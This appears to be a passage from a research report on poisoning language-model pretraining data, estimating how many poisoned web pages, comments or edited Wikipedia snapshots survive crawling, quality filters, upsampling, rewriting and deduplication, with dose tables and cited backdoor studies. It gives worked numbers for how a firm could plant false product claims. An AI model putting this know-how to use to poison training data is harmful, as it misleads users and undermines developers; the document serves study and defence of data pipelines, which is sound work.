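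The procedure doesn't check whether a page is true, so it treats a poisoned page in the top bucket like any other page there. With the gentler curve, the page's share of the training data is 4.6 times its share of the deduplicated pool. At the limit of 7, it is nearly 13 times. A poisoned page in the bottom 40% has no effect, so two publishers with equal numbers of pages can deliver very different doses.

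The usual alternative to repeating high-scoring pages is flat filtering, which keeps a top fraction of pages and treats them all alike. To compare the two, the developers trained models of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, imitating the repetition that the full run would need. The flat filters kept the top 50%, 30%, 10% or 5% of pages, which meant repeating them between 1.1 and 11.1 times. The developers measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts the correct answers better.

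Quality-aware upsampling scored 1.000 on question answering, 0.740 on mathematics and 0.719 on code, where lower scores are better. The best flat-filter results were 1.031, 0.843 and 0.880. In a separate comparison, upsampling by quality without the topic weights scored 1.022, 0.821 and 0.809, still better than every flat filter but by less. The method therefore looks sound on these benchmarks, which gives other developers a reason to copy it. None of the tests measured whether the models became easier to mislead.

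*K2-V2* reaches a similar result by a different method. A filter model and a formatting score selected about 22% of its web documents. These contain a fifth of the web text but supply 27% of the training tokens, compared with 30% from all the remaining web documents. Most of the selected documents also appear again with generated questions and answers attached, which adds another 16%. These shares imply that the model trains on each word of the selected documents about five times as often as on each word of the rest. Copy counts explain some of the gap, because the selected documents were more likely to have had near-copies and therefore to be repeated through rehydration.

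### How many poisoned pages balance one article

Suppose that Wikipedia has an article which says that the firm's grinder overheats, and the firm publishes n pages which say that it does not. The model sees the article r times. Let q now be the chance that a poisoned page gets through every step from the crawl to the final filter, and suppose that the model sees each surviving page once. The firm's pages then provide nq exposures on average. If the article and the pages are equally long, exposure is equal when

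n = r / q

| Recipe | Repetitions of the article | Pages needed if q is 30% | Pages needed if q is 5% | Pages needed if q is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.4 | 11 | 68 | 340 |
| LLaMA | 2.45 | 8 | 49 | 245 |
| *K2-V2*, with the extended version | about 5 | 17 | 100 | 500 |
| *Olmo 3*, main stage | 0.68 | 2 | 14 | 68 |

These are small numbers for a firm that has published 5,000 pages. In the hypothetical example where 6% of its pages survived, publishing 83 would have been enough to match an article repeated five times.

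Even fewer poisoned pages are needed if training repeats them too. When the model sees each surviving page s times, n becomes r / (qs). With q at 5%, the 14 pages needed under Olmo 3's recipe fall to two if every survivor lands in a top bucket with seven repetitions. Under K2-V2's recipe, the 100 pages fall to about 20 if each survivor appears five times, as is typical of pages that pass its filter. It may also be better to count statements than pages. If an article of several thousand words mentions the overheating once and each of the firm's pages denies it in three places, the firm needs a third as many pages.

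Counting only exposures to a Wikipedia article can understate how much poisoned text is needed to outweigh it. The article is rarely the only text making its claims, because reviews, news reports and forum posts may say the same thing. Questions generated from Wikipedia in midtraining add exposures not included in r. A model might also learn that encyclopedia text tends to be right and give it more weight than its frequency would suggest.

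But exposure may also overstate it, because most products have no Wikipedia article, and many articles never address the claim that a poisoner cares about. Even a relevant article appears in the same words each time, and verbatim repetition may be a poor way to teach a fact. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) reports experiments in which small models learned the details of invented people. It cites the researchers' earlier finding that when each person's biography always used the same sentences in the same order, models memorised the text but could answer almost no questions about it. Five repetitions of an article might therefore teach less than five pages that make the opposite claim in five different ways.

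In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, thorough learning also took far more than a handful of repetitions. Their models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Those models were small and had to store as many random facts as they could hold, so the thresholds don't carry over directly to a large model. Still, they suggest that a few repetitions of one article matter less than the number of other documents that state the same fact.

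### Whether models learn to trust a source

If models learn which sources are reliable, one Wikipedia article could offset far more than r/q poisoned pages. Three lines of research are relevant to this possibility.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture of useful and junk text. One eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies that each appeared 100 times. The rest came from junk biographies of 100 million different people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. These models stored about 20 times less of the useful knowledge than models trained without junk, although both saw every useful fact equally often. Longer training narrowed the gap to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000.

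The researchers then put one special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. At 100 exposures, the loss in stored knowledge shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. At 300 exposures, the models stored as much as models trained with 100 exposures and no junk. The models learned from training alone that the text after the token was worth storing.

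This effect is large, but it concerns how much a model can store, not how it handles conflicting claims. The junk biographies described other people, so they contradicted nothing in the useful ones. Every biography was invented, and the useful ones differed from the junk because they recurred. A firm that repeats the same claims on thousands of pages under one domain name would also supply recurring text. If a developer labelled documents by domain, the model might learn to store the firm's claims efficiently too, though nobody seems to have tested this.

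In the same experiments, however, when the junk described only 1,000 people over and over, the models stored the useful knowledge as well as they did without junk. By analogy, 5,000 pages advertising one grinder should not affect a model's knowledge of other subjects, and a developer would see no sign of them in benchmark scores.

Source labels also help in real pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each document's web address before its text, then removes the addresses near the end of training so that users don't need to supply them. The method sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could also improve the finished model's performance or reduce harmful output, which shows that the models connected addresses with kinds of text. The experiments did not test what happens when sources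 disagree about a fact, and they did not cover post-training. The researchers have no detailed explanation of why the method helps.

The closest evidence that language models can trust some sources more than others comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned models on short definitions tagged with random strings. Definitions with one tag agreed with the question-and-answer pairs in the same set, and definitions with another tag did not. They then fine-tuned the models on new definitions with the same tags but no question-and-answer pairs. The models made more use of the new definitions that carried the reliable tag. A model can therefore learn that a marker goes with reliable statements, and then learn more from later text that carries it.

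That is the mechanism that would protect Wikipedia, but the experiments tested it in a much simpler setting, where a tag was either present or absent and predicted reliability by design. Standard pretraining omits source labels, so a model has to recognise an encyclopedia article from its style, which other pages can share. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also did not test how many repetitions of an unreliable claim it takes to outweigh one reliable statement. None of the three studies varied Wikipedia's weight and measured how well the model resisted contradiction, and neither the Olmo 3 report nor the K2-V2 report contains such a test, so the size of any advantage from trust, beyond the effect of the r exposures, is unknown. A developer who wants Wikipedia to count for more would do well to label it, since models used labels in all three experiments.

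### When the favoured source is poisoned

Giving a source more weight also gives its errors more weight. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and editors often undo vandalism within minutes. However, developers train on snapshots that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a schedule, not on the live site. A false edit that is present when the snapshot process copies the article stays in that snapshot, even if an editor removes it from the site soon afterwards.

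Carlini and colleagues estimated how much of Wikipedia an attacker could alter this way. The snapshot process worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so they could predict when it would reach each article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They compared these predictions with 18 months of edit records. About 32% of reversions in those records came more than an hour after the edit. They concluded that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They used only public records and made no edits.

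The researchers call the figure conservative because it assumes only one attempt per article and the least favourable timing errors. But it ignores edit limits and bans on attackers' addresses, which would stop anyone from altering 6.5% of the encyclopedia at once. The figure is best read as the chance that a single false edit to an ordinary article reaches the snapshot. For a firm that cares about one article, that chance of roughly one in 15 per snapshot is not negligible, and edits to obscure articles probably last longer than average.

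Of 35 non-English Wikipedias that the researchers analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Non-English training data also tends to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

A successful edit turns the article's r exposures against the firm into r exposures in its favour. The firm would need 2r/q web pages to produce the same swing. With q at 5%, that is about 200 pages under K2-V2's recipe and about 27 under Olmo 3's. K2-V2's extended set could make its figure much higher if the edit affects the article's summary and other articles link to it.

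Deduplication can make poisoning worse. K2-V2's deduplication favours copies from curated sources, so if the snapshot contains the altered copy, it keeps that copy and removes the correct ones found elsewhere on the web.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences and sent them to Wikipedia. The first is to copy articles in random order over a longer period. If the copying were spread over 24 hours and editors took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, this would protect 89.5% of articles from a short-lived edit. The second is to hold each snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Holding it for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither defence helps against a subtle falsehood that editors accept.

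Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshot process. It does report that six image datasets adopted a separate defence, which lets users check that an image has not changed since the dataset's release. Training recipes have changed more since then. Olmo 3's main stage uses 0.68 repetitions of its snapshot, so a false edit has a much smaller effect there than it would have had in GPT-3's training. But both open recipes use 2023 snapshots in models released in 2025, so an error that editors corrected long ago can still reach a new model.

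### Rewriting as a form of weighting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages, often in the style of an encyclopedia, and train on the new versions. This upsamples the pages' content in different wording. If a developer keeps the original page and adds m rewritten versions, and a planted claim survives each rewrite with probability v, the claim appears in the training data 1 + mv times on average for each original page that contains it.

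Graf and colleagues measured v for several kinds of poison. For each kind, they inserted the poison into between 257 and 310 web documents that had passed the quality filters. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia sentences. Claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Random characters placed after a trigger phrase survived in 1.2%, and word-for-word repetitions of a question survived in 1.0%. When the poison was a harmful answer to a question containing a trigger, the content of the answer survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%.

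Rewriting therefore offers some protection against backdoors, which need the exact trigger phrase, but little against untriggered poisoning, which needs only the meaning. With three rewrites per page, the 300 surviving grinder pages in the earlier example would give the model about 890 exposures to the firm's claim. The varied wording might also make the claim easier to learn than verbatim copies. The rewrites are in the style of Wikipedia, which could make the claim more influential if models do give more weight to that style.

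It is less clear whether rewriting raises the claim's share of the data. Graf and colleagues did not measure how many ordinary claims survive rewriting, so their test gives a survival rate but no enrichment ratio. If rewriting preserves 90% of ordinary claims, planted claims become a smaller share of the data. The result also comes from one rewriting model and one prompt, and a prompt asking for a summary or the removal of advertising could give a very different figure.

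Generated questions have a similar effect. For *K2-V2*, a language model wrote questions and answers about the web documents that had passed the quality filter. In a check of 8,000 documents, a second model judged that on average more than 95% of the pairs were fully supported by the document. The answers therefore usually match the page, even if the page is false. The developers found that the best questions were about concrete details, such as dimensions, price and warranty. A grinder page that passes the filter could therefore reappear in the training data as a product question, with the firm's own claim as the correct answer.

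## Tests that put poisoned text through quality filters

Repetition and rewriting only help pages that pass the developer's filters. Those filters remove most of the web, but they select pages based on how they are written rather than whether they are true. In published tests, between 0% and 94% of the poisoned text passed, depending mostly on how closely it resembled ordinary writing of its kind. None of these tests used pages like the grinder firm's.

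### How the filters score a page

Rule-based filters count surface features of the text. Many open pipelines use rules that DeepMind wrote for Gopher, its 2021 language model. One rule discards pages in which too many lines, paragraphs or phrases repeat. Another discards pages that contain fewer than two common English words such as "the" and "with". C4, an early cleaned version of Common Crawl, drops lines that lack a closing punctuation mark. The rules in *Olmo 3* also remove pages with too few letters and any page that contains common spam phrases.

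These rules remove a lot of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that, in a sample of Common Crawl, the repetition rule alone left 45.3% of the text and the common-word rule alone left 50.4%. Crude spam often fails these rules because much of it consists of keyword lists and repeated phrases, with few complete sentences. A well-written advertisement has none of these faults. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish language model, says that such rules leave in grammatical but worthless text, including gambling pages, advertising and pages written for search engines.

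Its developers therefore added a quality classifier, which they built in stages. A large language model scored about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5, and they trained a mid-sized model to reproduce the scores. That model matched the score exactly 70.7% of the time and came within one point 93.9% of the time, but it was too slow to run on a whole corpus. They used its decisions to train a much smaller model, which ran about 90 times as fast and matched its decisions on 94.4% of test documents. Because each trained model only approximates the one before it, the final filter may pass or reject a page near the threshold by accident.

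The classifier used to filter DCLM learned from labeled examples instead of scores. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports a training set of about 400,000 documents, half positive and half negative. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, and from popular posts in a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The negative examples were a random sample of web pages that had already passed rule-based filters. The classifier uses fastText, which classifies a page by its words and short phrases and can't assess its reasoning. DCLM keeps the 10% of pages with the highest classifier scores.

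A page scores well if its wording resembles that of a helpful explanation. None of the training examples is labeled as spam, but spam tends to score low because sales pitches, contact details and keyword lists are common in the random web sample and rare in explanations.

The developers chose the positive examples by trial. Models trained on pages selected with these examples averaged 41.0 on a set of 22 tasks, against 35.7 when Wikipedia supplied the positive examples. They also tried keeping the fifth of pages with the highest PageRank, a score based on links from other pages, which a publisher can't raise simply by changing a page's text. However, this produced slightly worse models than adding no filter at all (26.1 against 27.5, in a smaller test), so a developer has no reason to use it.

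A classifier of this kind can also penalise honest text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that one trained on DCLM's examples may have learned to treat news articles and other text not in question-and-answer form as low quality. If so, a newspaper report that the grinder overheats could score below the firm's own page.

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value. Its developers had a language model, Llama 3 70B, score sample pages from 0 to 5 using a list of criteria, then trained a 110-million-parameter model to predict those scores. The usual threshold is 3, but *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that the average FineWeb page scores only 1.19. An advertisement scores low because it teaches little, but most other pages score low too.

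Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3, excludes the lowest-scoring 40% of pages in each topic, whereas DCLM applies one threshold to all pages. Dolma 3's fastText classifier is trained on DCLM's positive examples plus two collections of chatbot conversations. A page about coffee grinders is ranked only against other pages about home and hobbies, many of which are presumably shop pages, while DCLM would also compare it with explanations of physics. The top 60% of pages in each topic pass Dolma 3's filter even if all of them are bad.

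The threshold also limits how far a filter can raise the poison's share. If a filter keeps a fraction k of ordinary pages, the enrichment ratio cannot exceed 1/k. The limit is 10 for DCLM's classifier and 1.67 for Dolma 3's cut. A stricter filter can therefore concentrate high-scoring poison more.

### Poisoned comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues developed HalfLife, a method for estimating the chance that injected text reaches a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot for comment sections. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced comments in the stored copies with poisoned question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through Dolma 3's text extraction and filters.

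| Stage | Passing this stage | Left, from all pages | Left, from pages with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% | 100% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% | 20.7% |
| English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% | 8.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% | 3.9% |

The three filter stages together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The overall figure of 0.13% applies to a page picked at random from the crawl, and only 3.4% of such pages take comments. An attacker can check for this before writing a comment, which raises the chance to about 4%. In Souly and colleagues' work, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. Getting that many into the training set takes about 190,000 attempts on random pages, or about 6,300 on pages that take comments.

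Even the 4% depends on the choice of pages. The English filters removed 60% of the pages that reached them, and an attacker who posts only on English pages would avoid most of that loss. If those pages pass the other stages as often as other pages, the rate would be nearly 10%.

Other factors lower the estimate. The sample contained only pages that Common Crawl had fetched, so the estimate assumes that the crawler returns after the attacker posts. It also doesn't account for moderators or spam protection. In a larger sample of pages with comments, only 23% let people post without an account.

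The poison itself made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which gives the poisoned versions an enrichment ratio of 0.76, and the researchers do not regard the effect as significant. Pages with comments seem to do slightly worse than other pages anyway. Olmo 3's rules and language check kept 15.4% of all web documents, and if the quality cut keeps 60% of those, about 9% survive. (This is a rough comparison, because Olmo 3 used older snapshots and removed duplicates before scoring.)

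Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had survived. Survival did not rise significantly, which makes sense because the filters score the whole page and a few dozen words barely change the score. Document-level duplicate removal had no effect either, as expected from the arithmetic for pasted comments.

One of the test comments claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page containing it scored only 0.003 on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, but it passed easily because the threshold for its topic was 0.00001.

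A comment is more likely to pass a quality filter when it sits on a well-written page by someone else, but the grinder firm's pages pass only if their own text is good enough.

### Fluent text with deliberate errors

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of whole poisoned documents. The researchers studied tools that opponents of AI training use against crawlers. One tool, Poison Fountain, is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors, and website operators can redirect crawlers to it. The researchers collected 2,000 responses from it in August 2026, of which 968 were text and 1,003 were code. Three of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found defects such as invented facts, broken logic or misused functions in 69.6% of the text and 66.5% of the code.

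They then ran the text through reproductions of three pipelines, alongside 1,904 unfiltered pages from Common Crawl and several other kinds of text.

| Text | Survives FineWeb | Survives C4 | Survives DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Raw crawl, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

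The poison's enrichment ratio is 1.5 under FineWeb and 3.3 under C4, but most of this apparent advantage comes from language, because these pipelines discard non-English pages and only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English. One way to correct for this is to use the survival rates that the researchers report separately for raw pages that passed the language check. Another is to divide the overall survival rates by 28.1%.

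| Compared with | Ratio under FineWeb | Ratio under C4 |
|---|---|---|
| All raw pages | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Raw pages that passed the language check (33.2% and 46.8% survived) | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| Overall rates divided by 28.1% (31.0% and 54.4%) | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Either way, FineWeb's pipeline cut the poison's share of English text by more than half, while C4's left it roughly unchanged.

The uncorrected ratios still show how a document's share of the whole finished dataset changes, since removing other languages raises the share of every English document. But this raises the share of independent English reviews just as much, so it gives the grinder firm no advantage over its critics. The corrected ratios are the relevant ones for a dispute between English pages.

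DCLM kept too few documents to support a ratio between its rates, with one from the Poison Fountain text (0.1%) and about four from the raw crawl (0.2%). The reproduction may also be stricter than the original, since the DCLM pipeline kept 2.1% of the raw text in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, although that figure counts tokens, not documents.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues learned more by applying DCLM's classifier on its own. 42.6% of Poison Fountain text scored above the threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl, an enrichment ratio of 3.8. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also gave Poison Fountain text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb pages (1.21 against 1.14), but both averages are so far below the cutoff of 3 that most pages of either kind would fail.

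A quality classifier can accept text that earlier stages of the pipeline would remove. Iocaine is a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, which contain titles, metadata and links but no article. DCLM's classifier, applied alone, put 89.7% of this output above its threshold. In the full pipeline, the language check and the rules removed all of it before the classifier ran. The survival rate for one stage is therefore a poor guide to the rate for the whole pipeline.

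For code, the researchers used the pipeline of StarCoder2, an open code model. The pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub, a ratio of 0.99. This test assumes that somebody uploads the poisoned code to public repositories, the source of StarCoder2's data.

### Format counts for more than correctness

Filtering didn't make Poison Fountain's output more accurate. Of the code that the researchers checked by hand, 66.5% was defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. Of 158 checked text documents, 70% were defective before filtering. FineWeb's pipeline kept 27 of them, and 23 of those (85%) were defective, though 27 documents are too few to show that filtering raised that share.

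Of the Poison Fountain text that FineWeb's pipeline rejected, 97.2% failed one Gopher rule, which requires most of a page's words to include at least one letter. The rule doesn't check for errors, so FineWeb's low ratio doesn't mean that the pipeline detected them. Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removes real documentation even more often. The pipeline kept 0.3% of the real manuals in the test. The grinder firm's pages are ordinary prose and would probably break this rule less often, so their ratio could be well above 0.4.

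Text can pass quality filters without making sense. Nepenthes, another crawler trap, strings words together according to how often they follow each other in real writing, producing text that looks like sentences but means nothing. When the researchers generated such pages, FineWeb's pipeline kept 6–7% and C4's kept 4%, far below the rates for real English pages. But pages from a similar trap built by a blogger survived FineWeb at 69.1% and C4 at 63.6%, which are enrichment ratios of 2.1 and 1.4. The sample had only 55 distinct pages, so the FineWeb rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the blogger's page format, filled it with different generated text and found that the format explained the high survival under FineWeb.

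Classifiers respond to style as well. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz instructed a language model to restyle 100,000 FineWeb pages as encyclopedia text while preserving the information. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of pages moved from clear rejection to acceptance. Two NVIDIA classifiers behaved similarly, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. Most restyled pages still did not pass.

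Part of the problem comes from the language model that supplied the original scores. Three people applied the same criteria to 100 of the pages, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most with restyling, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller. Even a more accurate scorer would measure only educational value, and a clear, well-organised page that gives the wrong boiling point of water might still score well.

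Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested three published attacks: film reviews with a hidden trigger word, code designed to make a model suggest unsafe completions, and examples that teach a chatbot to drop its refusals when it sees a trigger. Content again made little difference to how much text the pipelines removed. Each poisoned set's survival rate was within 6.4 percentage points of its clean counterpart's. In a separate test of individual filters, the trigger word lowered the reviews' survival rate by 3.4 points. All of that loss came from a perplexity filter, which removes text that a language model predicts poorly, and the published pipelines don't include one.

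### Why optimised gibberish fails

A filter caught all the poisoned text in a test from *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a way for a dataset's owner to detect whether someone has trained a model on it. The method makes a model give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. It does this with token sequences chosen to change the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret itself would. Less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to produce the secret response.

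The search does not require readable text, and it produces strings of unrelated words and word fragments. When the researchers ran an NVIDIA quality classifier over the poisoned dataset, it rated every crafted poison as low quality. A developer who discards low-quality text would therefore remove them all, so the survival rate and the enrichment ratio would be zero.

Bouaziz and colleagues say that a perplexity filter would also catch their poison. But such a filter favors predictable text, which has low perplexity, so it would rank Poison Fountain's text above real web pages. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb pages.

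This contrast arises because the two kinds of poison work differently. *Winter Soldier*'s text works through its effect on the parameters, and any change that made it readable would have to preserve that effect. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise the text, but they expect that later work could make it stealthier. Untriggered poisoning works through the meaning of its text, so the same fluent prose that persuades a person can also poison a model. The grinder firm can therefore write fluently without making its poison less effective.

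The backdoor documents of Souly and colleagues, which combine normal text with a trigger and gibberish, fall between these extremes. Neither *Winter Soldier* nor *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested them, so the share that would survive filtering is still unknown. This matters because the figure of 250 documents includes only those that reach training.

### Pages that praise a product

The grinder firm's pages are readable, probably accurate about dimensions and price, and one-sided, unlike gibberish or text full of random errors. Nobody seems to have measured how often pages that praise one product, person or company pass quality filters, compared with other pages on the same subject. This is the most important gap in the evidence on filtering, because a poisoner who uses no trigger would publish pages like these.

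The indirect evidence is mixed. Olmo 3's spam-phrase rule would remove some promotional pages. Its developers also had a stricter rule for PDFs, discarding any in which spam and search-engine keywords made up more than 0.4% of the words, but they describe it only for a collection of academic PDFs, where advertising is presumably rare.

*MoganBert-TR* reports that rules alone don't remove advertising. Zyphra found a cluster of nearly a million near-duplicate documents, apparently advertisements, in DCLM, which has one of the strictest published filters. So advertisements can pass a strict filter in large numbers, although the rate is unknown. If the firm's pages pass filters at the same rates as Poison Fountain's text, their share of English text could fall by 60% or nearly quadruple, depending on the filter.

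Automatically placed advertisements hardly ever reach the filters. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million slots for them on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl doesn't run the code that a browser uses to fill them. In a separate test, the researchers ran that code on 10,000 pages and still found no text written by an advertiser. A firm that buys banners therefore adds nothing to the training data. The study left out sponsored articles and affiliate links, which publishers build into their own pages.

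The missing measurement would not be hard to make. WebOrganizer can label pages by topic and by format, but Olmo 3's developers sorted pages using only the topic labels. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a similar pair of labels to choose a varied sample of pages for training a quality classifier. A researcher could collect promotional pages and independent reviews of the same products, run both through several pipelines and compare the survival rates. Comparing promotional pages with the web as a whole would be less useful, because differences in language and topic would distort the result.

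### If developers filter less

Developers may eventually stop filtering for quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tested whether they should by training models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of a raw Common Crawl pool. The samples ranged from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and each model could repeat its data many times. For the smallest sample, the paper compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half of the text, and the strictest, the full DCLM pipeline, kept 2.1%.

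With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted text from three cleaner datasets better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. The smallest model never caught up when trained on the unfiltered text. When the researchers deliberately added junk, random strings of letters did little damage to larger models, and extra web pages with their words in random order usually helped. The researchers suggest that a large enough model can process junk separately from useful text, while a small one has to use the same parameters for both.

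They expect repeated false claims to be an exception, since a model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will presumably learn it. They argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. To check this, they searched for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. Documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. In astronomy, for example, the averages were 2.03 supporting documents and 0.14 contradicting ones.

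This is reassuring about facts like the distance to the moon, which nobody profits from misstating. But commercially motivated pages about a particular coffee grinder could easily outnumber the rest. The researchers allow for an exception when false text looks like good text, which fairly describes what a poisoner publishes when the attack uses no trigger.

Without quality filters, more poisoned documents would reach training. The following rates leave out duplicate removal and apply only if the developer also drops the language check.

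| Poison | Survives with filters | Survives without filters |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a page that accepts comments | 4% | 72% |
| Poison Fountain text, FineWeb's filters | 13% | 100% |
| Poison Fountain text, C4's filters | 51% | 100% |
| Optimised gibberish | 0% | 100% |

Without filters, the poison's enrichment ratio is 1 by definition. Dropping FineWeb's filters would multiply Poison Fountain's share of English text by about 2.5, dropping C4's would barely change it, and dropping DCLM's classifier would reduce it by about three quarters. Less filtering could therefore weaken a fluent poison that the filter favours, because more ordinary text would dilute it.

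Backdoors are the greater worry here. If Souly and colleagues are right that the number of poisoned documents determines whether a backdoor works, diluting them with clean text gives no protection. A developer who trained on the whole unfiltered pool would include every surviving copy, and the model would see each one again every time the pool was repeated. The training data would also include gibberish that today's classifiers remove completely. But with a fixed number of training tokens, the developer could use only part of the larger pool, and the number of poisoned documents used would rise or fall with their share of the pool.

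Developers are unlikely to drop their filters soon. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that unfiltered text would overtake text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules at about 10^30 computing operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. The projection extends results from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so it could be far too high or too low. The experiments also left out post-training and source weighting, both of which could change the outcome.

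Selecting for quality still improves current training recipes. In *DataComp-LM*'s tests, keeping the top 10% of pages gave an average score of 41.0, compared with 38.7 for the top 20%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes repeating pages according to 20 quality tiers, as Olmo 3 did. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for mobile phones, reports that favouring educational pages improved performance and made training more efficient.

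These results conflict with *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* less than they seem to, because the paper agrees that filtering still matters when compute is scarce. Most developers don't have enough compute to train on everything, so they do better to train on the best pages. In practice, the threshold may also keep out less text than it appears to. The developers of the German model kept pages that scored at least 2 for educational quality, then had pages that scored between 1.5 and 2 rewritten to improve them. Under a recipe like that, a grinder page that narrowly fails the filter could still reach the model in a better-written form.

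## Training experiments on duplicates that survive removal

The dose formula counts every page that survives curation as one document, however closely it resembles other surviving pages. Near-duplicate removal deletes the closest copies but misses many looser ones, so a training set can still hold hundreds of variants of one text. In training experiments on small models, a lightly edited copy adds most of what an exact copy would add to memorisation, and a paraphrase adds a third as much or less.

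### What removal did to memorisation

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters: one on C4 as released, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated strings of 50 tokens. They then generated 100,000 passages from each model with no prompt. They counted a token as memorised if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also appears word for word in the training data.

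After one pass over the data, 1.93% of the first model's output was memorised, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the other two, a reduction of ten times or more. After a second pass, the gap was somewhat smaller (1.57% against 0.26% and 0.17%).

However, when the researchers prompted the models with the opening of a C4 document, even those trained on cleaned data reproduced the rest more often if the document had originally had duplicates.

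Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the same three models more strictly. They gave each model a stretch of text from the original C4 and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. For strings with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, the model trained on unmodified C4 succeeded 3.6% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the model trained without repeated strings. Removing repeats reduced extraction only for strings with up to about 100 copies. Strings with at least 408 original copies were the easiest to extract.

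This is odd, because the original number of copies should not matter if removal worked perfectly. Carlini and colleagues suspect that it didn't, since any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates. The duplicates that Lee and colleagues found in C4 make this plausible. Much of the text was computer-generated and identical except for the names of places, businesses or products. In one template for advertising holiday flights, only the airports, countries, dates and number of weekly flights changed. A site that produces 400 identical copies of such a string has probably produced many more variants of it, which can remain after the identical copies are deleted.

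A rival explanation is that some heavily repeated strings are easy to predict. In a separate test on Google's T5 models, Carlini and colleagues found that strings with 138 to 158 copies were memorised more often than strings with 159 to 196, apparently because many strings in the first group were mostly blank space. They did not distinguish between the two explanations for the C4 models. Leftover variants can explain the result only if a model learns a string from altered versions of it nearly as well as from exact copies.

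### The Mosaic Memory experiment

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested this while working on copyright traps, which are unique strings that authors plant in their text to check later whether a model trained on it. They generated 100 strings of 100 tokens each and planted ten versions of each string in a public-domain book. One version was the original, and in the other nine they replaced a set number of tokens with plausible alternatives. They then fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, for one pass over the 100 books.

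To measure memorisation, they divided the model's error on each original string by another model's error on the same string, which corrects for strings that any model would find easy to predict. A low ratio suggests that the model has seen the string before. They calculated the same ratio for 100 strings that they had not planted.

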